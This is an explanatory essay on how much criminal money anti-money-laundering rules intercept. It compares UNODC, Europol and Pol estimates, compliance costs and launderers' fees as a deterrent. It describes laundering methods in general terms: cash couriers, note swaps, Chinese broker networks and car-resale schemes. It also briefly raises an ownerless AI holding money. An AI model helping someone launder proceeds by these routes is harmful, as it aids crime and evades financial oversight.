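# How much criminal money do anti-money-laundering rules intercept?

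## What criminal proceeds are and how an interception rate is calculated

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are laws meant to keep criminals from using the money they make. They make it a crime to hide where such money came from, and they require banks and many other firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicions. Nearly every country now has such rules (Ferwerda, *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, 2018). Authorities nevertheless take only a small share of what criminals make. Ronald Pol put the share at 0.1% worldwide, in a paper discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Europol, the EU's police agency, put it at about 1% for the EU in *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016).

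If criminals keep almost all their money, do financial controls stop anyone? The same question applies to an AI system that might come to earn or hold money while having no lawful owner, meaning no person or company legally answerable for what it does. Shutting such an AI out of the financial system would depend on the same controls that seem to take so little from human offenders. In both cases, what a low interception rate implies depends on how it was calculated.

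### What the rules require

Criminal proceeds are money or property gained from crime, before the offender spends, reinvests or hides any of it. Lawyers call the crime that produced the money the predicate crime. It may be a crime such as drug dealing, fraud, bribery or grand corruption, which is large-scale theft or bribe-taking by people at the top of a state. Money laundering is handling criminal proceeds to hide where they came from or who owns them.

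The legal offence is broader than that description suggests. Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, note that it covers even paying the proceeds of a crime into a bank account in one's own name. They also doubt that laundering is always a separate activity. Some launderers do have no part in the predicate crime. Lucy Edwards, a senior executive at the Bank of New York, and her husband laundered billions of dollars for Russians who were evading tax or concealing criminal gains, and had no other connection to crime. But Levi and Reuter found indications that offenders more commonly launder their own money, and in fraud the concealment is often part of the crime itself. The laundering offence adds little where the evidence for it would also convict the person of the predicate crime. It adds more where a bank's report first drew attention to the person or leads investigators to assets,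 or where prosecutors can tie someone to the money but not to the crime behind it.

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required US banks to keep records of accounts and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress did not make laundering itself a federal crime until 1986. Judge and Kashyap observe in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the $10,000 threshold has never changed, so inflation has made far more transactions reportable. In 1989 the G7 governments created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose Recommendations now set the international standard. FATF last amended them in June 2026.

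Under that standard, a firm must first carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who its customer is. For certain corporate customers in the United States, it must also identify the people who ultimately own the company. The firm must then watch for unusual transactions and file a suspicious activity report on any transaction or customer it suspects. The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyses these reports. These duties originally applied to banks, but in the United States they now also apply to casinos, car dealers, jewellers and pawnbrokers.

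According to Judge and Kashyap, American firms filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. That growth doesn't show whether the rules are succeeding or failing. Ferwerda argues that a rise in reports could mean that laundering has increased, that better detection is driving it away, or that banks have become better at spotting a constant amount of it. This is one reason much of the debate has turned to the amount of money taken from criminals.

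Authorities take money under three kinds of power. Freezing temporarily bars anyone from moving or selling assets, and here includes seizure and restraint before a final decision. Confiscation is a final decision that takes property or orders an offender to pay a sum equal to the gain from crime. Civil forfeiture takes property shown to come from crime and doesn't require a conviction.

The law of England, Wales and Northern Ireland is a fair example of how states restrain, confiscate and forfeit property. The Home Office's *User guide to Asset recovery statistics* (2026) describes it. A Crown Court judge can restrain a suspect's property before any arrest and without notice, though the suspect may still draw reasonable living expenses from it. After a conviction, the court decides how much the defendant gained and how much the state can recover, and makes a confiscation order. Civil forfeiture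 applies to cash, money in bank accounts and listed valuables such as watches and precious stones, in each case worth at least £1,000. To forfeit such property, the authorities need only show, on the balance of probabilities, that it came from unlawful conduct or that someone intended to use it in such conduct.

### From earning to recovery

Criminal money passes through several stages between the crime and the state's bank account, and less of it remains after each. Offenders spend part of what they earn on living, often soon and sometimes conspicuously. Europol stresses that they also reinvest in further crime before putting a share of their gains into the legal economy, so not everything they earn needs laundering.

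The remainder is savings. Levi and Reuter note that a large store of cash attracts both the police and other criminals, which gives successful offenders a reason to convert it into something safer. Saved money is not always laundered, since banknotes can sit in a wall for years, but financial controls apply mainly to offenders who save. Levi and Reuter remark that laundering sanctions penalise only savers, because someone who spends all the proceeds at once has laundered nothing.

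Investigators may then find some of the savings and freeze them. A court may later confirm the freeze with a confiscation order, but may not if the prosecution fails or proves a smaller gain. After an order is made, the state still has to collect the money. In the British system the offender usually has six months to pay, after which interest accrues, and an offender who refuses to cooperate can face an additional prison term. The payment need not come from criminal proceeds, since the offender may use lawful assets or somebody else may pay on the offender's behalf. Recovery here means only the money or property that the state has collected.

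Some of the money the state collects goes to victims. A British court can order that compensation be paid from the money collected under a confiscation order, before that money is used for anything else. In some EU countries, authorities return a good deal of seized property to victims before trial. The offender loses this property too, but Europol warns that it never appears in the confiscation statistics.

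### The rate as a fraction

The interception rate is the value that authorities take from criminals in a period, divided by an estimate of criminal proceeds or of laundered money:

interception rate = value taken ÷ estimated criminal proceeds (or laundered money)

*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a study by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, uses the term "interception rate". The rate's numerator can be the criminal money that authorities froze, ordered confiscated or collected. Its denominator can be everything criminals earned, or only the part they kept or laundered.

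An invented example shows how much the interception rate depends on which amounts are compared. Suppose the offenders in a country earn 100 in a year, spend 50 and save 50. The authorities freeze 4 of the savings, the courts order 2 confiscated, and the state eventually collects 1.

| Stage at which the value is counted | Amount | Share of the 100 earned | Share of the 50 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
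| Frozen | 4 | 4% | 8% |
| Ordered confiscated | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Collected | 1 | 1% | 2% |

Two analysts could agree on every fact about this country and still report rates of 8% and 1%, because one divides the amount frozen by offenders' savings and the other divides the amount collected by their earnings. The choice should depend on the purpose. Someone asking whether crime is profitable should compare the amount collected with total earnings, because offenders benefit from money they have already spent. Someone asking how well investigators perform has better reason to use savings, because a force that seized everything offenders had kept would still score only 50% on earnings. The collection rate also omits money returned to victims before trial, so if the authorities had also returned 1 of the 4 frozen to a defrauded company, the rate would remain 1% although the offenders had lost 2.

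Published rates use different numerators and denominators. UNODC divided the assets seized by the money available for laundering, which it estimated at $1.6 trillion for 2009 out of total criminal proceeds of $2.1 trillion. Europol's 1% is the share of all illicit market earnings that is finally confiscated, and its rate for frozen assets is twice as high. The UNODC and Europol rates are therefore not directly comparable, and they also cover different territories.

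The amount intercepted is better documented than the total criminal proceeds, but it also includes estimates. The Home Office groups British restraint orders into bands by value and counts each order at the midpoint of its band. An order over assets worth £110 million falls in the band from £100 million to £1,000 million, so it is counted as £550 million. Amounts collected are not estimated this way, which is another reason to prefer them where they exist.

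### Money from other years and from other causes

A rate for a given year normally divides the amount authorities took that year by that year's criminal proceeds, but the money taken seldom comes from the same year's crimes. Europol found that confiscated assets had often been under seizure for three to six years before the final decision, and the crime came earlier still. In Britain, offenders may pay off a confiscation order over several years, and the annual total includes payments on orders of any age. In 2022 the Home Office stopped publishing the number of payments because payments in a given year had no direct link to the orders courts made that year.

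When criminal earnings grow steadily, the delay in collection changes the interception rate but leaves a low rate low. If, in the example, earnings grow by 5% a year and the state collects money five years after offenders earn it, the 1 collected now came from a year in which offenders earned about 78 (100 divided by 1.05 five times over). The proper rate is then nearly 1.3% instead of 1%. The delay distorts the rate more in small countries and single years, where one large case can dominate the total, and in comparisons between stages. Europol's statement that about half of all frozen assets are eventually confiscated comes from dividing one average for 2010 to 2014 by another, and many of the assets in the two averages must have been different. Prices also change between stages. British statistics record cryptocurrency at its estimated value when the authorities seize it, and again at the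 amount it fetches when they convert it into ordinary money.

The other mismatch is that a rate used to judge AML rules should count only money recovered because of those rules, but the usual numerator counts all recovered money. If police watch a drug dealer, search the dealer's flat and find £20,000, British recovery statistics include the cash once a court has forfeited it, even though no bank identified the dealer or reported anything. The statistics also include money that a burglar pays under a confiscation order after an ordinary police investigation. If half the amount collected in the earlier example came from such cases, the duties on banks could account for the recovery of at most 0.5% of earnings.

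Confiscation powers can fairly be counted as part of the AML framework, as FATF does. But this supports the body of law as a whole and doesn't show how much identity checks and suspicious activity reports contribute. Those checks and reports are the costly part for banks, and the part an AI seeking an account would encounter first.

The numerator also omits benefits that add nothing to the sum collected. A bank report may help to convict someone who has no money left, or a bank may turn away a customer who then gives up. Ferwerda therefore lists confiscated proceeds and a reduction in predicate crimes as separate benefits of the policy. An interception rate also does not measure deterrence, meaning crimes that people do not commit because the expected gain has fallen, or displacement, meaning crime or money that moves to another method, place or asset. The two need to be distinguished because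 displaced crime or money has not disappeared.

The same low rate therefore supports several rival readings. One is that the rules fail. Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter, in an evidence review discussed in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), found no evidence that the rules have deterred laundering. Another is that the rules prevent crime, which seizures cannot show. Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred criminals well would leave little to capture. A third is that governments are to blame because they have the necessary powers but choose not to use them much. FATF (2025) rates more than 80% of jurisdictions at low or moderate effectiveness in recovering assets. The most sceptical reading is that the figures cannot support any of these conclusions, because many estimates of criminal proceeds are what Europol, borrowing Reuter's phrase,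 calls "mythical numbers".

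## The case that the rules take almost nothing from criminals

The argument that AML rules fail begins with the gap between criminal proceeds, estimated at trillions of dollars a year worldwide, and the few billion that authorities take, according to published counts. A critic can dispute either number, but the gap would still be large. To take even 1% of $3 trillion, authorities would need to take $30 billion a year, about ten times the amount in the best-known global estimates of what they take.

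This argument rests mostly on three estimates, which later writers tend to repeat. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), who study the economic effects of AML standards, put the share of criminal money intercepted at between 0.1% and 1.1%, citing UNODC, Europol, Ronald Pol and one other source. The range is therefore only as reliable as the methods behind these few figures.

### UNODC's 0.2%

UNODC put the global rate at "much less than 1%", and probably around 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The derivation takes only a few lines, in the part on laundering of a chapter about the social and economic effects of criminal money. UNODC used data that the US State Department had collected on seizures connected with money laundering. In 38 of the 62 countries analysed, authorities had seized some $3.1 billion in 2010 or the latest year available. UNODC compared this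 with $1.6 trillion, its best estimate of laundered money from a pooling of earlier studies:

$3.1 billion ÷ $1,600 billion = 0.19%

Uncertainty about how much money is laundered makes little difference to the conclusion. UNODC's estimates range from 2.1% to 4% of world GDP. The share intercepted is about 0.25% at the low estimate and 0.13% at the high one.

The numerator is the weaker part. More than 80% of the $3.1 billion came from North America, so all the other countries in the data together contributed less than $620 million. This is hard to reconcile with Italian records. An Italian Parliament document, using Interior Ministry statistics updated to the end of 2010, lists mafia assets worth €15.1 billion that the authorities seized in two and a half years. This is about €6 billion a year, or roughly $8 billion at the exchange rate of the time, which is more than twice UNODC's total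 for the world. Perhaps the American data left these assets out because Italy took them under anti-mafia laws and did not record them as laundering cases. Adding them would bring the total to about $11 billion and the rate to 0.7%. So 0.2% is probably much too low as a measure of everything authorities seize, although the claim of "less than 1%" still holds.

UNODC also compared seizures of criminal money with seizures of drugs. Authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, so UNODC asked whether launderers could really be so much smarter than traffickers, or whether something was wrong with the control system. It concluded that the international treaties and standards were adequate but that a number of jurisdictions had not put them into practice. The comparison is damaging but not quite fair, because cocaine has to cross borders as a physical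 object that is illegal everywhere, while criminal money can cross as a payment that looks like millions of lawful ones.

### Europol's 1.1%

Europol asked the EU's asset recovery offices, the national bodies that trace criminal property, for the value of the assets their countries had frozen and confiscated from 2010 to 2014. Of the 28 member states, 25 replied. Twenty-one offices gave figures for frozen assets, but only 15 could give any for confiscated assets, because courts in many countries do not report their final orders to a body that totals them. Some of the data covered only certain crimes or kinds of property.

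Europol got from these replies to an EU-wide rate in five steps:

1. It averaged each office's figures over the years for which the office had reported.
2. It averaged those results across offices, leaving out the highest and the lowest. This gave €96.3 million frozen and €38.8 million confiscated per country per year.
3. It divided these amounts by the average GDP of the responding countries, which gave 0.018% for frozen and 0.009% for confiscated assets.
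4. It assumed that the same shares held across the EU, where they came to about €2.4 billion and €1.2 billion a year.
5. It divided these totals by €110 billion, an estimate of the annual earnings of illicit markets in the EU by the research centre Transcrime. The results were 2.2% and 1.1%.

Europol concluded that 98.9% of estimated criminal profits "remain at the disposal of criminals". This is better evidence that the rules fail than UNODC's estimate, because it tracks the money through to a final court decision. The figure also remained in use. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that the 98% figure then being cited dated from 2016 and that there was no newer one. *New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy* (2023) reproduces a Europol statement that still put the captured share below 2%.

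The second step is where the estimate goes wrong. Dropping the extremes is a sensible way to describe a typical country, and Europol did it to be conservative. But a total for the EU has to include the country that takes the most, and in this survey that country took more than all the others put together. Europol's own tables give the values, here in millions of euros:

| Year | Highest value frozen | Average frozen, without highest and lowest | Highest value confiscated | Average confiscated, without highest and lowest |
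|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9,117 | 68 | 1,595 | 38 |
| 2011 | 6,944 | 82 | 1,945 | 44 |
| 2012 | 4,784 | 125 | 2,210 | 32 |
| 2013 | 4,400 | 113 | 3,991 | 54 |
| 2014 | 7,405 | 88 | 1,471 | 23 |

In each of the five years, the highest single values exceeded Europol's estimates for the entire EU of €2.4 billion in frozen assets and €1.2 billion in confiscated assets. The EU total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so these figures cannot all be correct.

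The tables also allow a rough estimate of what the offices reported in total. Multiplying each trimmed average by the number of offices it includes, then adding back the highest and lowest values, gives a yearly average of about €8.1 billion frozen and €2.6 billion confiscated, or 7.4% and 2.4% of €110 billion. The calculation involves no assumption about the countries that sent no figures, and complete data would raise both rates.

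Europol declined to publish an overall sum because some offices had supplied the value of everything they held at a certain date (stock data), while others had supplied the value taken during the year. A villa frozen in 2010 and still frozen in 2013 would be counted four times in yearly stock figures. If the largest values in the table are stocks, the recalculated rates are too high, possibly by a lot.

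Whether they are stocks depends partly on which country reported them. Europol does not name it, but Italy is the obvious candidate. The €6 billion a year in the parliamentary document is close to €6.5 billion, the average of the highest frozen values in Europol's table. The same document records confiscations of €3.1 billion over the two and a half years, or about €1.2 billion a year, compared with Europol's highest value of €1.6 billion for 2010. VareseNews (2014) reported that in 2013 a single Italian police force took €3 billion in assets from organised crime and proposed seizures worth over €5.2 billion to the courts. More recently, FATF's *Italy's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* put Italy's confiscations at more than €7 billion over its evaluation period. These figures don't prove that Italy was the country Europol left unnamed,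 but they are similar in size to Europol's, and it is hard to think of another member state for which that would be true.

If the country was Italy, the problem of stocks looks smaller, because the parliamentary figures count assets seized within a stated period. But the 30,561 assets in that document include 1,732 companies, and mafia families are likely to have built up much of this wealth over many years. Dividing its value by one year's criminal earnings therefore overstates the authorities' success. The valuations are also uncertain, since Europol found that financial investigators or appointed experts usually set them, using criteria that vary between countries.

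Other choices in the survey matter almost as much. Europol also reports that frozen assets average 0.05% of a country's GDP, nearly three times the 0.018% it used for the EU. It got the higher figure by averaging the countries' shares, so a small country counts as much as a large one. Applied to the EU's GDP, 0.05% would have given about €6.7 billion and a rate of 6%. The lower share is the better basis for a total because it weights countries by the size of their economies. It may still be too low, because Europol describes removing the two extreme offices from the amounts but does not mention removing their countries from the GDP it divided by.

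The survey's ranges are not margins of error. Europol puts the average frozen per country between €62.9 million and €129.6 million, and it set these limits a quarter of a standard deviation either side of the average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries differ, must therefore be around €133 million, which is larger than the average even after the extremes were removed.

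The 1.1% is best understood as a rate for the EU without its most active confiscator. Correcting for that omission at least doubles the rate, if the large values are what they seem to be. Offenders would still keep more than 97% of what they earned, so the correction does little to rebut the charge that the rules take almost nothing.

### Why Europol's rate is five times UNODC's

Someone who takes the two headline figures at face value might conclude that European authorities are about five times as effective as the world's authorities in general. Most of that difference disappears once both bodies' figures are set against the same estimate of criminal money. Europol used proceeds equal to 0.9% of EU GDP. UNODC put proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP and laundered money at 2.7%. The amounts that Europol estimated give very different rates depending on which of these an analyst chooses:

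| Europol's estimate for the EU | Divided by 0.9% of GDP (EU illicit markets) | Divided by 2.7% of GDP (UNODC, laundered money) | Divided by 3.6% of GDP (UNODC, all proceeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen: 0.018% of GDP | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.5% |
| Confiscated: 0.009% of GDP | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.25% |

(The rates in the first column differ slightly from Europol's 2.2% and 1.1% because of rounding.)

The amount Europol counts as confiscated is 1% of criminal proceeds if those proceeds are €110 billion, and 0.25% if they equal the world average of 3.6% of GDP. The lower rate is close to UNODC's. It is probably too low for the EU, because UNODC found that criminal proceeds tend to be a larger share of GDP in developing countries. However, the €110 billion covers only earnings from illicit markets and leaves out other profit-making crime.

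Part of the gap remains when both rates are measured at the same stage. UNODC counted seizures, and the nearest European equivalent is frozen assets, which amount to 0.67% of laundered money, still more than three times UNODC's 0.2%. UNODC had little data from outside North America, which could explain much of the remaining difference.

Europol's percentages are higher than UNODC's because the two made different estimates of how much crime there was relative to the economy. In a footnote, Europol wrongly attributes the gap to its having compared recovered assets with all illicit proceeds, whereas UNODC compared them with laundered proceeds only. Laundered proceeds are the smaller amount, $1.6 trillion against $2.1 trillion, so using them raised UNODC's rate. Had UNODC used all proceeds, its rate would have fallen from 0.2% to 0.15% and the gap would have been wider.

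### Pol's 0.1% and the cost of compliance

Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who has researched AML policy at La Trobe Law School in Australia, has done more than anyone to argue against the rules using these rates. His 2018 study *Uncomfortable truths?* used the share of criminal funds that authorities seize or forfeit as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. In *Ron Pol details his research*, he reports that countries' own data gave rates from 0.1% to 3.3%. New Zealand had the highest, but Pol thinks its true rate is lower because the official estimate of criminal proceeds left out important kinds of crime.

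The United States was not in the study, but Pol worked out a rate for it from FATF's evaluation of the country. American authorities took between $4.4 billion and $4.6 billion through forfeiture in 2014, about 1.2% of the estimated $364 billion a year in proceeds from drug dealing and financial crime. Pol points out that the $364 billion excludes tax evasion, human smuggling and corruption, and including them would lower the rate further.

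Two unusual items account for most of the American seizures in 2014. Ledger Insights' *Anti money laundering has less than 1% impact on crime* looked at the same evaluation and found that, of the $4.2 billion seized, $1.7 billion related to Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and $1.2 billion was a payment by Toyota to avoid prosecution over car safety. Without them, $1.3 billion is left, or under 0.4% of $364 billion. There is a good case for keeping the Madoff money in, since his fraud was a crime for profit, but Toyota's payment seems to have little to do with laundering.

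In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Pol looked at the whole world rather than individual countries. He wrote, in the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1%. Elsewhere he presented this rate as an update of UNODC's 0.2%. The rate is lower mainly because his estimate of criminal funds is larger, since UNODC had counted almost exactly the same $3 billion in seizures a decade earlier.

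Pol's figure for the world is also too low, since it is smaller than his own figure for American forfeitures in 2014. He warned that the data are "poorly validated" and that findings "cannot be definitive", and on this point the warning was justified. Adding the highest national confiscation value in Europol's survey for that year, €1.5 billion (about $2 billion), to the American figure would give more than $6 billion from two countries alone. That would double Pol's rate, but still only to 0.2% of $3 trillion.

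Pol's paper also implies a still lower figure, 0.05%, by saying that criminals keep "up to 99.95 percent" of their proceeds. The words "up to" make 0.05% the bottom of his range, although Ledger Insights reported it as his assessment. On proceeds of $3 trillion, authorities would take $1.5 billion. Counting at a later stage could easily produce a difference of this size. If authorities freeze 0.1% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscate half of what they freeze, the proportion Europol found in the EU, the final share is 0.05%.

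The paper became widely known for comparing the money recovered from criminals with the cost of compliance. Pol put the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion a year, over a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. He added that governments take another $8 billion a year from businesses in penalties, which by his figures is more than they take from criminals, and asked whether lawful enterprises were the real target.

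Other estimates of the cost are of the same order. Fracassi and colleagues cite direct costs of $200 billion to $400 billion. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a group critical of the rules, quotes an article in *The Economist* reporting a survey by the analytics firm LexisNexis that put spending by financial institutions above $180 billion. That sum includes compliance with sanctions, which serve a different purpose. If the cost is $180 billion and the amount recovered is the $6 billion from two countries, the ratio falls from a hundred to about thirty. For the United States alone, Ledger Insights compared $26.4 billion in annual bank costs with $2.2 billion in federal forfeitures for 2019, a ratio of twelve, but it also noted that most of those forfeitures had nothing to do with AML work. Pol's ratio of a hundred to one could therefore be too high or too low, but on any plausible estimate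 the rules cost more than the money confiscated.

Perhaps the rules were never meant to take money from criminals. Compliance uses staff time that could go to other work, whereas confiscation moves existing money from an offender to the state or a victim. The benefit to weigh against the cost of compliance is therefore the harm prevented by reducing crime. On Pol's figures, that cost of $300 billion is a tenth of annual criminal proceeds. If each dollar criminals earn does a dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent about a tenth of profit-making crime to be worth their cost. For drugs, UNODC reports social costs of about twice the traffickers' income. At that ratio, preventing a twentieth would be enough, which is still demanding.

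### From a low rate to a failed policy

When results disappoint, governments extend the same duties to new industries and fine banks for carrying them out badly. Pol calls it "a convenient fiction" that banks are the problem and suspects the core of the policy instead. In an article for The Mandarin, an Australian publication on government, he argues that additional compliance targets the 0.1% of criminal finance that the system already handles well and ignores the other 99.9%. He wants rules built around a measurable reduction in crime. It is less clear what those rules would contain, and Pol acknowledged in reply to a reader that his studies identify gaps, not solutions. Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, concluded more bluntly that governments should scrap the main AML laws, which it also opposes because they make banks spy on customers.

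The inference has a gap. Pol distinguishes a policy's outputs, such as arrests and seized assets, from its outcomes, which are changes in the amount of crime and harm. He criticises FATF for rating countries on outputs and calling them outcomes. But seized assets are outputs too, so by his own definitions an interception rate does not measure an outcome.

In *A criminal asked to design anti-money laundering laws*, published in The Conversation, Pol writes that the system "has almost no impact on crime". Later in the article he asks whether it stops crime and answers "Who knows?", because nobody designed the system to show its effect. His evidence supports only the second statement. The first would follow if the rules could reduce crime only by taking money, but he accepts that they also trigger alerts and lead to arrests.

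One version of this reply, which some defenders have put to Pol, is that the rules exist to fight laundering and should not be judged by their effect on crime. Pol responds that laundering matters only because of the crime behind it, so a system that left crime untouched would have little point. That seems right as an answer to those defenders, but it does not resolve the question of measurement. It also assumes that the rules have one agreed purpose. When Ferwerda asked policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors around the EU what the purpose was, they gave a range of answers besides the obvious one of reducing laundering.

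Confiscation at 1% or 2% of criminal earnings is a far lighter burden than the taxes on most lawful businesses. An offender who feared only confiscation would have little reason to stop. If the rules reduce crime appreciably, they must do so in other ways, such as by helping to imprison offenders or making criminal money harder to use.

Critics have evidence that does not depend on interception rates. If the rules made criminal money hard to use, the price of laundering it should have risen, but Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no sign that laundering is becoming more difficult or expensive. Their review did find evidence that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises.

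The amount authorities seize can be only loosely related to the amount of crime. They were seizing more than 40% of the world's cocaine supply, a far higher rate than anyone has achieved with criminal money, and UNODC estimates that dealers still sold $85 billion worth in 2009.

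## The case that the rules prevent crime that seizures do not show

Offenders lose money to launderers as well as to the authorities. Someone who can't simply pay criminal proceeds into a bank has to hire a launderer, disguise the money alone, or keep it in a form that is awkward to spend. Defenders of AML rules argue that these losses discourage crime, and that seizure figures omit them because the state never receives the money.

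The blog Moneyness, in *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), calls such losses the "AML tax". Its example uses financial records that Dutch police seized from six operations carrying cocaine money from the Netherlands to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. The operators swapped small notes for €500 notes, which cost 3%, then paid couriers 2% to 3% to fly with about €300,000 hidden in a suitcase. With air fares, lost shipments and the brokers' profit, the service cost 10% to 15%, compared with about 0.5% for a bank transfer. Moneyness argues that if the rules did nothing, the traffickers would have used a bank and kept the difference.

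Officials make a similar case less explicitly. According to Plenitude Consulting's summary, *US Treasury Releases 2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), the Treasury's latest assessment describes criminal networks such as professional launderers as making crime more profitable. If so, obstructing those networks should make crime less profitable. Europol's *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) goes further and calls asset recovery itself "a powerful deterrent", but the same paragraph puts the share of criminal money taken below 2%. At that rate, any deterrent has to come mainly from the other costs to criminals.

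### Laundering as a cost of crime

The argument is that people who commit crimes for money commit fewer when they expect to gain less, and that AML rules reduce the gain by making it more expensive, slower or riskier to turn the proceeds into usable money. If both claims are true, the rules prevent some crimes and make others less profitable. Neither effect appears in seizure data, because a crime that nobody commits has no proceeds to seize, and the fees that reduce a criminal's profit go to the launderer.

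The argument starts with the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which people offend if they expect to gain more from crime than from their alternatives. Eide's 2000 review of empirical studies found that crime tends to fall as punishment becomes likelier or harsher, although that evidence concerns punishment, not the cost of laundering. Masciandaro modelled the decision to launder in *Money Laundering: the Economics of Regulation* (1999), and Ferwerda added laundering to Becker's model in *The Economics of Crime and Money Laundering* (2008). In Ferwerda's version, an offender who escapes conviction for the crime still has to launder the proceeds, which costs money and brings a second risk of conviction, for laundering and then perhaps for the original crime.

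Ferwerda shows that expected gain falls as laundering becomes more expensive, conviction for it becomes more likely, or the sentence gets longer. Ferwerda assumes, but does not show, that AML rules bring about these changes.

A simpler formula is enough to show why a fee could matter more than confiscation:

expected gain = proceeds × (1 − laundering cost share) × (1 − chance of loss) − expected punishment

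A hypothetical crime brings in $100,000. The offender would pay $200,000 to avoid a prison sentence and has a 20% chance of receiving one, so the expected punishment is equivalent to losing $40,000.

| Situation | Proceeds the offender expects to keep | Expected punishment | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee and no confiscation | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| 1% chance of losing everything | $99,000 | $40,000 | $59,000 |
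| 10% laundering fee | $90,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $89,100 | $40,000 | $49,100 |

The 10% laundering fee cuts the gain by $10,000, ten times as much as the risk of confiscation does. Someone who could earn $55,000 lawfully would still choose the crime if confiscation were the only threat, but not if they had to pay the fee. When an offender faces both the fee and the risk of confiscation, the authorities take $900 on average, so seizure data would include less than a tenth of the $10,900 the offender expects to lose.

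In this example, if bank reports raised the chance of prison from 20% to 25%, the expected punishment would rise by $10,000, the same amount as the fee.

### What launderers charge

There is little evidence on what launderers charge. One reason, Levi and Reuter note, is that police can convict a launderer without knowing the fee and do not record it systematically. The figures come from undercover operations, seized accounts and investigators' impressions. The most recent are in California Insider's *China Became World’s Largest Money Launderer*, in which American drug agents describe how Chinese brokers took over the market for laundering cartel money in 2015 and 2016.

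| Period | Service | Charge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | US agents posing as launderers for drug traffickers | 4.5%, or 5% for fast service | Levi and Reuter |
| Reported in 2001 | Cayman Islands bank for fraudsters and tax evaders | $5,000 for an account, plus $3,000 a year | Levi and Reuter |
| Reported in 2002 | Commissions in a study that the US Treasury cited | 4% to 8%, at times up to 12% | Levi and Reuter |
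| Up to 2006 | Laundering for drug dealers, according to investigators | 7% to 15% | Levi and Reuter |
| 2003 to 2011 | Carrying cash from the Netherlands to Colombia | 10% to 15%, at most 17% | Moneyness |
| Before 2015 | Laundering for cartels, according to US agents | 10% to 15% | California Insider |
| From 2015 | Chinese brokers working for cartels | Close to zero for several years, then 0% to 6% | California Insider |

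A 10% fee is therefore realistic for drug money, at least before 2015, but not for all crime. A fraudster who kept $1 million in the Cayman bank for five years would have paid about $20,000, or 2%. Drug traffickers pay more partly because they have to get rid of large amounts of cash in small notes every week.

Some of these charges cover only part of the laundering. The Dutch couriers delivered banknotes to Colombia, where the traffickers still had to get them into a bank. An offender can also lose more than the launderer receives. Levi and Reuter give the example of a shopkeeper who charges 5% to mix criminal cash with the shop's takings, then has to add another 5% for sales tax on the invented sales. In a real case, a launderer known as "Ray" bought cars on credit for a drug organisation, paid off the loans early in cash and resold the cars for cheques. The organisation's cost was whatever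 it lost on the loans and the resale. A commission rate can therefore understate the total loss, which is what should deter an offender.

The fall in fees after 2015 counts against the claim that the rules make laundering expensive. In *China becomes the world's largest money launderer*, Wu (2025) quotes Brian Clark of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, who calls the Chinese service "cheap, fast, and almost guaranteed". Wu also reports that the service has added billions to cartel profits. Levi and Reuter had warned that the price may fall only because the service has become worse, but Clark's description suggests it has improved. FinCEN (2025), the US financial intelligence unit, lists Chinese laundering networks among the most significant laundering threats to the American financial system.

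Fees probably fell because the brokers have a second set of customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, China limits how much of its currency people may exchange, and some want more dollars than they can legally buy. A broker who sells them a cartel's dollars can make money on that sale and charge the cartel very little. People evading China's exchange controls would then, in effect, cover much of the cost that AML rules impose on drug traffickers.

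Launderers do seem to respond to the rules. Gerbrands, Unger and colleagues (2022) found in *The effect of anti-money laundering policies* that laundering networks used more foreigners and companies after the EU announced a new directive in 2015. Such arrangements presumably take more effort, but the rules discourage the original crime only if the launderer charges the criminal more as a result.

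### Offenders who avoid the fee, and criminals who receive it

Many offenders never need a launderer. Levi and Reuter suggest that only criminal incomes above perhaps $50,000 a year have to be disguised, and retail drug dealers in Washington, DC, earned an estimated average of $28,000 in 1988. The high-level dealers who do need a launderer account for no more than 25% of drug revenue.

A 10% fee therefore costs the drug trade as a whole at most 2.5% of its revenue. An importer may lose ten times as much to the fee as to a 1% risk of confiscation, but the trade as a whole loses only two and a half times as much. Levi and Reuter similarly calculate that if a tougher system raised the fee from 10% to 15%, drug prices would rise by only 1.25%. Even a large improvement in the rules would therefore probably do little to reduce drug use.

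High earners can also decide that laundering isn't worth the price. Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*, models an offender who compares what money is worth clean with what it is worth dirty. Suppose a dirty dollar buys a dealer only as much as 93 clean cents. The dealer will pay up to 7 cents to clean it, but will spend it dirty if the fee is 10 cents. However high the rules push the fee, this dealer never loses more than 7 cents in the dollar. Haak concludes that stricter rules move offenders from laundering towards spending dirty money directly, so a fall in laundering is not good evidence that criminals are worse off.

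The limit can change, however. When car dealers and jewellers have to report suspicious customers, dirty cash becomes less useful too. The dealer in the example might then value a dirty dollar at 85 cents instead of 93.

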